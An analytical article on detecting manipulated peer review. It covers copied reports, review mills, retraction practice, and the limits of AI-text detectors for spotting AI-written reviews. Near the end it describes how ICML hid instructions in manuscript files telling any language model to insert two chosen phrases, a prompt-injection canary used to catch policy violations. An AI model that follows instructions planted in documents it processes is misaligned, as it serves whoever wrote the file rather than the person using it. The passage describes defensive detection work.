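Warning signs usually matter in combination, according to COPE's *How to recognise potential manipulation of the peer review process* (2017). Each sign below makes fraud more likely when staff find it together with copied text, but most could have an innocent explanation, which staff should rule out first.

| Further evidence | Innocent explanation to rule out |
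|---|---|
| The reports have different reviewers' names | co-review, or one person with two accounts |
| Many accounts repeat several of the same texts | a journal's form, or a template shared by colleagues |
| The author suggested the reviewer | an honest suggestion of someone who knows the subject |
| The reports contain the same unusual errors | a shared template that contains the errors |
| The reports demand citations to the same people | a standard reference in a small field |
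| The report and the manuscript came from the same internet address | colleagues on one university network, which is still a conflict of interest |

COPE's 2021 guidance sorts such signs by how much confidence an editor should place in them. Fast, favourable reports with similar wording justify only medium confidence. They do not undermine a manuscript by themselves, and the editor should investigate or ask for an explanation. COPE recommends checking whether the authors suggested the reviewers or have published with them, and whether the same people are reviewing many manuscripts.

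High confidence that a review is fraudulent requires evidence such as an invented email address for a suggested reviewer, an email address shared by several supposed reviewers, or a report sent from the same IP address as the manuscript. Even then, COPE tells editors to let the authors respond to the evidence.

A publisher can look up most of this in its own records, but it should not count the same evidence twice. Pasting in an old report takes a minute, so a copied report will often arrive quickly whether the reviewer is lazy or works for a paper mill. Speed is a useful warning sign when nobody has noticed any copying, but it adds little evidence of fraud once the copying is known.

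### What the number of flags can't show

Two hypothetical archives each hold 500,000 reports. The first contains 500 fraudulent reports, and the software flags 80% of them and 0.4% of the legitimate ones. The second contains 2,000 fraudulent reports, and the software flags 95% of them and 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Fraud is rare | Fraud is more common |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent reports | 500 | 2,000 |
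| Fraudulent reports flagged | 400 | 1,900 |
| Innocent reports | 499,500 | 498,000 |
| Innocent reports flagged | 1,998 | 498 |
| All flags | 2,398 | 2,398 |
| Share of flags that are fraud | 17% | 79% |

Both publishers could announce 2,398 suspicious reports, but five out of six flags would be wrong at one publisher and one out of five at the other. The percentages are invented, but IOP Publishing's total of nearly 2,500 matches could have come from either kind of archive.

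The general formula is:

share of flags that are fraud = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all reports that are fraudulent, s is the share of fraudulent reports that the software flags, and f is the share of innocent reports that it flags. Dividing the number of flags by the size of the archive gives the bottom of the fraction, but not how much of it comes from fraudulent reports.

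A publisher can estimate what share of its flags are frauds by investigating a sample. If staff thoroughly investigated 50 flags picked at random, they would expect to find about 8 frauds in the first archive and about 40 in the second. Chance could change these numbers by a few, but not enough to confuse the two archives. The sample would not show how many frauds the software had missed, which is 100 in both archives.

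A second piece of evidence adds more when it is much more common among fraudulent flagged reports than among innocent ones. In the example's first archive, the odds that a flagged report is fraudulent are 400 to 1,998, or about 1 to 5. If staff then find a sign that is 20 times as common among the fraudulent reports, the odds become 20 to 5, and the chance of fraud rises from 17% to 80%. A sign that is only twice as common would raise it to 29%. A free email address is probably closer to the second kind of sign, since COPE notes that many honest authors use one.

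### What happens to the reviewer

A reviewer whose report matches another has a right to reply. IOP Publishing promises in its ethical policy that its Research Integrity team will contact accused people "in every instance" and let them comment before it commits to a course of action. The team may ask the journal's editorial board for advice and contact the person's institution. It can also demand proof of identity if it suspects someone has used another person's name. The policy sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

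The promise would mean little if the reviewer couldn't see the evidence. Reports are confidential, so the company may be unable to send one reviewer another's full report. It could still show the accused reviewer the matching passages, since they already appear in that reviewer's report, and ask where they came from.

If a paper mill has created an account in a real scientist's name, any question the company sends to the account's email address will reach the mill, so COPE tells editors to write to the scientist's address at their organisation. Under COPE's *Peer review manipulation suspected during the peer review process* (2018), the editor also checks whether the reviewer can independently give details of the manuscript. Someone whose name was stolen can't do this, and someone who pasted in a report without reading the paper perhaps can't either.

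IOP Publishing does not list its penalties. The company's code classes reviewing in another person's name as misconduct that it will not tolerate, but neither the code nor the ethical policy sets out a ban, its length or a way to appeal. Without a fixed scale, the company can treat a careless first offence mildly, but reviewers can't know what they risk and outsiders can't tell whether it treats similar cases alike.

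Other journals do ban reviewers, as Bioinformatics did in 2019. Piniewski and colleagues complain that such bans are often temporary and apply only at the journal that imposed them. They want journals to share information about misconduct and the people they have banned. One group of editors compared this to penalty points on a driving licence. Piniewski and colleagues also cite a simulation in which banning dishonest reviewers improved the quality of published papers.

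A real journal first has to identify the dishonest reviewers correctly. If the publisher with the first imaginary archive banned everyone it flagged, it would punish five innocent people for each guilty one, assuming one report per person. A shared list would spread each mistake to every journal that used it, and a wrongly listed reviewer might never learn why the invitations had stopped. Sharing a name makes sense if an investigation has found the reviewer guilty and the reviewer has had a chance to reply, but not on the basis of a flag alone.

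Publishers also have to consider honest reviewers who resent the checks. Piniewski and colleagues suggest that editors may have avoided checking reports for fear of losing reviewers who would feel "oppressed". Politely asking reviewers about a match will probably annoy fewer of them than rejecting their reports without explanation.

### Manuscripts still under review

When a journal has to replace a copied report, the editor can limit the delay by inviting a new reviewer while the investigation continues. If the original reviewer has a good explanation, the journal simply has an extra report.

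Organised fraud takes much longer to resolve. COPE advises editors to suspend peer review as soon as they suspect it and to ask the authors or reviewers for an explanation. If the answers are unconvincing, the editor contacts the authors' institutions and may remind them every three months. If the institutions still haven't replied a year after the first contact, COPE advises rejecting the manuscripts. Honest authors could therefore wait a year and then have their paper rejected because their university didn't reply. This procedure is suitable for a batch of manuscripts with several signs of fraud, but far too heavy for one manuscript with one recycled report.

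IOP Publishing's policy also lets it reject a manuscript, or withdraw an acceptance, when it suspects a breach of ethics, but it corrects or retracts a published article only after a full investigation. The difference is understandable, because authors can submit a rejected manuscript elsewhere, while a retraction stays on their record. But a copied report is the reviewer's offence, and authors should come under suspicion only if something connects them to the reviewer.

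Authors who have already revised a paper in response to a copied report may have added citations they didn't want. IOP Publishing asks authors to tell its Research Integrity team if anyone pressures them to cite irrelevant work, and an editor who discards a report should let them undo the changes they made because of it.

### Papers already published

A copied report means that one reviewer of a published paper probably didn't check it, but the paper may still be correct. The journal has to find out whether anyone else checked it. COPE's *Peer review manipulation suspected after publication* (2018) covers a similar problem, a reviewer with a real name but a suspicious email address. If the editor gets no satisfactory explanation, the editor should check whether the other reviewers had enough expertise. If they did and their reviews are sound, the paper can stand. Otherwise the journal should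 have the paper reviewed again, and then leave it unchanged, correct it, retract it or add an expression of concern (a notice that warns readers about an unresolved problem).

Retraction is the harshest of these. COPE updated its *Retraction guidelines* in September 2025, and Kim Eggleton of IOP Publishing was among those who reviewed and edited the text. The guidelines describe retraction as a way to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". They list compromised peer review as a reason to retract, and the new version names fake reviewers, use of a paper mill and citation manipulation as ways it may be compromised. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the guidelines also recommend that, before a mass retraction, journals offer to have a paper reviewed again if its authors had no part in the fraud.

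Publishers have often retracted papers in bulk. In July 2025, Frontiers began to retract 122 articles after finding a network that had undermined their peer review. Frontiers acknowledged in its notices that its investigation could not determine whether all the authors, editors or reviewers knew about the misconduct (Retraction Watch, *Frontiers to retract 122 articles, links thousands in other publishers’ journals*, 2025). Elsevier retracted 120 papers from one biology journal between June and August 2026 for manipulated peer review in special issues (Retraction Watch, *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*, 2026).

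MDPI responded more mildly to the review mill that Oviedo-García had uncovered in its journals. Its interim report of 13 February 2024 covered 84 papers. In 70 of them, reviewers had recommended two to four references, according to Knowledgespeak's *MDPI addresses potential misconduct in peer review process*. MDPI promised updates, but seventeen months later neither Oviedo-García nor Dorothy Bishop had heard of any. Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, therefore looked up all 84 papers by hand between 18 and 20 July 2025.

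| What Bishop found | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 46 | 55% |
| A notice that the journal was looking into the paper | 13 | 15% |
| A correction | 23 | 27% |
| The tab with the review reports removed | 2 | 2% |

More than half of the papers still carried no warning, although MDPI had known which ones they were since at least February 2024. Some of the 46 may have had enough good reviews from other reviewers to stand unchanged, but readers could not tell whether the journal had checked this or done nothing.

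Most often, the journal had corrected the record by deleting the mill's report from the website and saying so. It had usually also removed the references that the reviewer had demanded, which at least takes back what the mill gained. But deleting a report often renumbered the remaining ones, so earlier public comments about "reviewer 2" now seemed to refer to someone else. Leaving the report online and marking it as invalid would be clearer.

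The inconsistency may come partly from how MDPI makes decisions. *Amending the Scientific Record*, on the publisher's blog, explains that a journal's editorial board decides whether to retract a paper and that its editor-in-chief determines the best course of action. The 84 papers were in 23 journals, so many editors may have been involved.

The two papers whose reports disappeared are harder to explain. In *MDPI statement* (2024), a response to criticism of unannounced changes to papers, the publisher promised "maximum transparency" about updates and said it would announce even non-scientific changes as minor corrections. Bishop lists the two papers separately from those with a correction or notice, which suggests that the journals had announced nothing.

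### Authors who did nothing wrong

MDPI requires at least two reviews for each paper. If the journal deleted one of a paper's only two reviews, it had to find another reviewer, sometimes two or three years after accepting the paper. Some of the new reviewers were satisfied. Others wanted substantial changes to papers that the authors had long considered finished. Bishop would have been "incandescent" in their place. As far as Bishop could tell from the public record, a few authors agreed to revise and others did not.

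These authors have a good case. The journal chose the reviewer, failed to notice the boilerplate and accepted the paper. The authors may have changed their text and added useless references because the journal led them to believe an expert had asked for these changes. By the time of the new review, the student who did the experiment may have left and the equipment may be gone.

But the journal also has a duty to readers, who assumed that at least two experts had checked the paper. If a new reviewer finds a serious error, the journal can't ignore it just because the authors are innocent. A fair solution would be to require changes only for errors that affect the results and make all other changes optional. If the authors refuse to correct a real error, the journal can publish an expression of concern or, if the findings are unreliable, retract the paper.

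The wording of the notice matters to these authors too, because a vague notice about "peer review integrity" leaves readers to suspect everyone named on the paper. COPE's *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023) advises journals not to imply that any individual is guilty unless an institution's investigation supports it, and to leave out details that would help others avoid detection. A journal can follow this advice and still state that one reviewer's report was invalid and that it has no evidence against the authors, if that is true.

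MDPI appears to have published no further update on the 84 papers by early December 2026. In a July 2026 post, *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, it described an enlarged research integrity team with a section for investigations after publication, and a tool called Cite Lens that flags problematic citations. The post does not mention the review mill. These measures could help with future cases, but it remains unclear whether the journals still plan to act on the 46 untouched papers.

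Bishop could check MDPI's work only because Oviedo-García had published a list of the papers. No such list exists for the matches at IOP Publishing, so nobody outside the company can do the same check there.

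## Fake reports that text matching misses

All the copied reports described so far were found because someone could search both copies. Text matching doesn't work when the other copy is in another publisher's archive, or when the wording is new and there is no other copy.

### Copies at other publishers

The review mill that Richardson traced produced reports on 104 articles from at least seven publishers. Suppose there were exactly seven publishers, and each article had one report with the same text. If every publisher ran its own checker, each checker would miss the first copy it received but could catch the rest, for a total of 97 reports. A shared checker with access to all seven archives could catch 103. Separate checkers would therefore work almost as well as a shared one against a large mill, provided that every publisher had its own.

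Separate checkers would do much worse against someone who reuses a text only a few times. If a reviewer sent the same report once to each of the seven publishers, separate checkers would catch nothing, while a shared one would catch six copies. A publisher that holds only two of a mill's reports can see that they match, but can hardly tell that they belong to a network.

Holst presents IOP Publishing's offer to share its know-how as a way to disrupt review mills, and it would probably work against large ones. Other publishers could use the method, but each would still check only its own archive, so a reviewer who submits the same report once to each publisher would go unnoticed.

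### What the STM Integrity Hub shares

Publishers already pool some information to catch fraud. Their trade association, STM, runs the STM Integrity Hub. STM (2026) reported in June that more than 50 publishers use the hub and that it screens 200,000 papers a month. Its 20 tools look for different warning signs. Publishers intercept about 1,000 submissions a month, or one in 200, because they suspect a paper mill.

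The Hub's search for manuscripts that authors have sent to several journals at once depends most on members pooling their data. According to Elsevier's page *Collaborating to safeguard confidence in research*, Elsevier developed the technology and shared it with the other members. In May 2024, when the Hub screened a tenth as many manuscripts as it does now, more than 1% of them were duplicate submissions (van Rossum, 2024, *The Research Integrity Hub*). Members also contribute to a watch list of fake email addresses and domains. STM quotes Eggleton as calling the duplicate submission check "unique", so IOP Publishing evidently accepts this kind of comparison for manuscripts.

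Public descriptions of the Hub do not mention reviewers' reports. STM's *Integrity Hub* page describes a service that analyses submitted articles, and STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) lists monitoring peer review among the things publishers do themselves. Publishers contact one another when a case involves several of them, and may well compare suspicious reports then, but only after someone has noticed the case.

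### Obstacles to a shared archive of reports

Piniewski and colleagues want a shared list of banned reviewers, which would cover only people a journal has already caught. No group of publishers appears to have announced a shared database of review reports.

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. IOP Publishing promises to keep the reviewer data and review content in its checker confidential. A report may describe unpublished results, and the references it suggests can reveal the reviewer's identity even if no name is attached. SAGE's concern about personal data would also apply.

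A shared archive would also have to keep reports much longer than the Hub keeps manuscripts, because a reviewer may reuse a report years later. Van Rossum told a reader that the Hub compares only manuscripts under review and removes each one once the journal has decided on it.

Publishers are also competitors. STM stresses that they collaborate within competition law and that each decides for itself how to use the Hub's information. Two publishers could presumably use a shared archive to discover that their reports match, but an agreement among all members to stop inviting the reviewer would be legally riskier. It could also be unfair. The reader who wrote to van Rossum argued that people on any list of offenders should be told and have a chance to object.

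Publishers could avoid some of these problems by exchanging MinHash signatures instead of texts. They would have to agree on one formula for calculating the signatures, and two publishers would look at the actual reports only if the signatures matched. However, anyone with a copy of a report could calculate its signature and find out whether the report was in the database, so the signatures would need protection too.

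Published reports need no such agreement. For *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) collected almost 99,000 of them from five journal sources and released them under licences that allow reuse. A publisher could add these to its own archive immediately, and would then catch reviewers who copy published reports, as well as mills whose reports other journals have published. IOP Publishing has not said whether it has considered this.

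### Generic reports in new words

Day warned in 2022 that text matching misses reports with unique text, and even an archive of every report ever written would not change that. At the time, dishonest reviewers had to write unique text themselves, which removed most of the incentive to cheat, but a language model can now produce it in seconds.

The text is new because a language model builds it one word at a time, usually choosing at random among several likely words. If two runs had a 70% chance of agreeing on each next word, they would produce the same ten words in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The chance of two identical 200-word reports would be practically zero. The model can also fill a stock criticism with details from the manuscript, as in these two invented comments:

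> The experiments on solar cells cover only one temperature. A wider range would support the claims better.

> The authors test their gas sensors at a single humidity level. Testing at others would strengthen the conclusions.

Both ask for tests under more conditions, which a reviewer could request for almost any experiment. But they share no two consecutive words, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

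AI-written reports used to be easier to recognise by their vagueness. In one test, Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, wrote reports on 20 cancer papers from the journal eLife. They looked professional but gave no deep or specific feedback, according to Briefly's *'A serious problem'*. That result is now out of date. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-generated reviews were better, on every measure they could construct, than those of well-paid experts whose reviews had been judged unusually good by editors and authors.

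An editor can no longer assume that a specific, well-argued report came from a person who read the manuscript. Not every AI-written report will be specific and well argued, since a reviewer may use a weak model or a careless prompt. King and Worthington cite a comparison of reviews of 119 BMJ Open articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

### Whether AI-written reports resemble one another

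If AI-written reports made similar points whatever the manuscript, software could find them by comparing meaning instead of wording. Gusev tested how similar reviews are on a large scale, mainly with reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that publishes them. A language model listed the problems raised in each review and grouped those that were the same. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list:

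o(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

If one review raises five problems and the other eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

The average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference. In those two years, when an AI detector had flagged two reviews of a paper, they overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Rewriting human reviews with a language model raised their overlap by less than one point, so a shared AI style can explain only part of the difference.

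Reviews of different papers overlapped by only 0.2% in 2026 and 0.1% in 2027, partly because the method counts two problems as the same only if they concern the same part of a paper. But Gusev also compared whole reviews using embeddings and found that reviews of different papers in the same area had become hardly more similar, although AI use had grown enormously. The Duplicate Review Checker looks for one report sent for several manuscripts, and on this evidence, comparing meaning would not help it find AI-written reports.

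Comparing reports on the same manuscript may help. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) had several language models review a paper, then measured how closely each point in a suspicious review matched the models' points. AI models tend to raise the same points, while people raise more unusual ones. The program combines this comparison with statistics about the wording. With a threshold that wrongly flagged one human review in 1,000, it caught 76% of the AI-generated ones.

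To use this method, a publisher would need to generate several AI reviews of every manuscript on a system that kept the manuscript confidential. Like any comparison of meaning, the method would also provide weaker evidence than copied text does. Duarte and colleagues used reviews from 2025 models for training, and newer models may raise less predictable points.

### How common AI use is

In a survey by the publisher Frontiers in late 2025, more than half of about 1,600 academics said they had used AI for reviewing. Use is highest among early-career researchers, according to Poon's *Beyond disclosure*. Such surveys count anyone who has used AI at least once, perhaps only to correct grammar, so they don't show how many reports a language model wrote.

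AI detectors examine the reports themselves. The American Association for Cancer Research screened its reports with the Pangram detector and found probable AI text in about 5% of those from 2024. The share was much higher at ICLR a year later. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but it tested reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and classified none of them as fully AI-generated.

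Gusev ran two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on reviews from conferences and journals. Both used thresholds that flagged only one in 1,000 reviews from before 2023.

| Reviews | Period | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR | 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| PLOS journals | 2024–26 | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| F1000 platforms | 2024–26 | 29.3% | 22.5% |
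| Copernicus (geoscience) | 2024–26 | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| BMC Medicine | 2024–25 | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| SciPost (physics) | 2024–26 | 11.5% | 3.1% |

The MELD detector shows a steep rise in AI use in ICLR reviews over one year, while GigaCheck shows almost no change. Part of the gap arises because MELD flags many more human-written reviews that a language model only polished. If IOP Publishing's rates were similar to those at SciPost, whose field is closest to its own, the number of its reports that look AI-written would be 6 to 23 times the number the checker has found to be duplicates. Many of the reports that look AI-written might still comply with IOP's rules.

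The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) shows how much the estimate depends on the method. In 2026 it forbade some reviewers to use AI at all. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report three measures of how many broke the ban:

| Method | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden phrases in the manuscript file | about 1.5% of reviews caught |
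| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted AI use |
| Pangram, on a sample | about 48% of reviews not classified as fully human |

The hidden phrases catch only reviewers who give the file to a language model and use its output. The survey covered any use of AI, but it excluded the people the conference had caught, and others may have lied or not replied. Pangram also counts mixed texts and makes some mistakes. The true rate of rule-breaking is probably far above 1.5%, but the exact figure is unknown.

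Reports that PLOS put notices on 55 articles because of AI-generated reviews remain unconfirmed, so they are not reliable evidence for these estimates. Routledge (2026) announced updates to PLOS's AI policies on 2 December in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*.

### What AI detectors can prove

An overlap checker gives an editor two matching texts to compare, whereas an AI detector examines one text and gives it a score. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on human and AI writing. In either case, the editor has no original to show the reviewer, who can deny having used AI.

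The error rates vary widely. The following figures show how many AI-generated reviews each detector caught when its threshold wrongly flagged about one human review in 1,000:

| Detector | AI reviews caught | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 2% | Duarte and colleagues |
| RADAR | 15% | Duarte and colleagues |
| EditLens | 61% | Duarte and colleagues |
| GigaCheck | 66% | Gusev |
| Sem-Detect | 76% | Duarte and colleagues |
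| MELD | 100% | Gusev |

The two tests used different reviews, so the ranking is only approximate. EditLens, the model that Emi used at ICLR, caught 96% of AI-written reviews when Duarte and colleagues allowed it to wrongly flag one human review in 100. MELD's perfect score comes from 5,000 reviews that language models wrote from the papers alone, but real reviewers often mix their own text with a model's.

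IOP Publishing has received about half a million reports since 2020, or roughly 83,000 a year. A false positive rate of one in 1,000 would lead to about 80 wrong accusations a year, and a rate of one in 100 would lead to about 800. Permitted editing would lead to many more, because MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a language model had polished without changing their content. If a fifth of IOP's reviewers polished their reports this way, MELD would flag more than 6,000 acceptable reports a year.

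Other detectors have the same weakness. Saha and colleagues tested five on 50,156 reviews and found that they often labelled human reviews polished with an LLM as AI-written (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). Gusev warns against using detector results to punish an individual reviewer.

ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on all reviews for its 2026 conference and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, only about reviews that both had classified as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews themselves. A journal editor could likewise treat a detector's result as a reason to read the report more carefully.

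ICML's hidden phrases provide much stronger evidence. The organisers hid an instruction in each manuscript file telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer is extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They also checked every match by hand. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken the rules, according to the corrected version of *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026).

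A journal could also hide instructions in manuscripts, since it supplies the file that the reviewer reads. This would suit IOP Publishing's rules well, because giving the file to a language model itself breaks them. But the journal may lose the trust of honest reviewers.

### Permitted help and fabricated reviews

IOP Publishing allows reviewers to use AI only to polish or translate their reports. They may not upload any part of the manuscript to an AI tool, have AI summarise or evaluate it, or use AI to find references. If they do, the company may disregard some or all of the report.

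ICML's more permissive policy let reviewers who were not under the ban give the manuscript to a language model to help them understand it, as long as the service didn't train on the data and kept it only for a limited time. They still could not ask the model for strengths, weaknesses or questions for the authors. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 36.5% of the reviewers under this policy admitted at least one forbidden use, some because they were unsure what the policy allowed.

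Some conferences and journals use AI reviews openly. The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, and PLOS describes a fast track at the journal NEJM AI in which two AI-generated reviews help editors decide. These reviews are not fake, because their source is disclosed, but the same text would be fake if a reviewer submitted it as their own assessment.

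Disclosing AI use doesn't always make a review acceptable. PREreview, a website where researchers review preprints, has found people who published many reviews very quickly and properly declared that they had used AI. It still expects every review to have a human author, according to *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026).

A tired reviewer and a paper mill with a false reviewer account could both submit AI-written reports of equal quality and originality. No analysis of the wording would tell the two reports apart, so an investigator would have to rely on evidence about the account.

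Review mills that want citations have to name the papers they want cited. A language model can word the request differently every time, but the same authors will keep appearing in the suggested references. Even if no two reports shared a sentence, a publisher could search its own archive for the PubMed numbers of those papers, as Richardson did with published reports.
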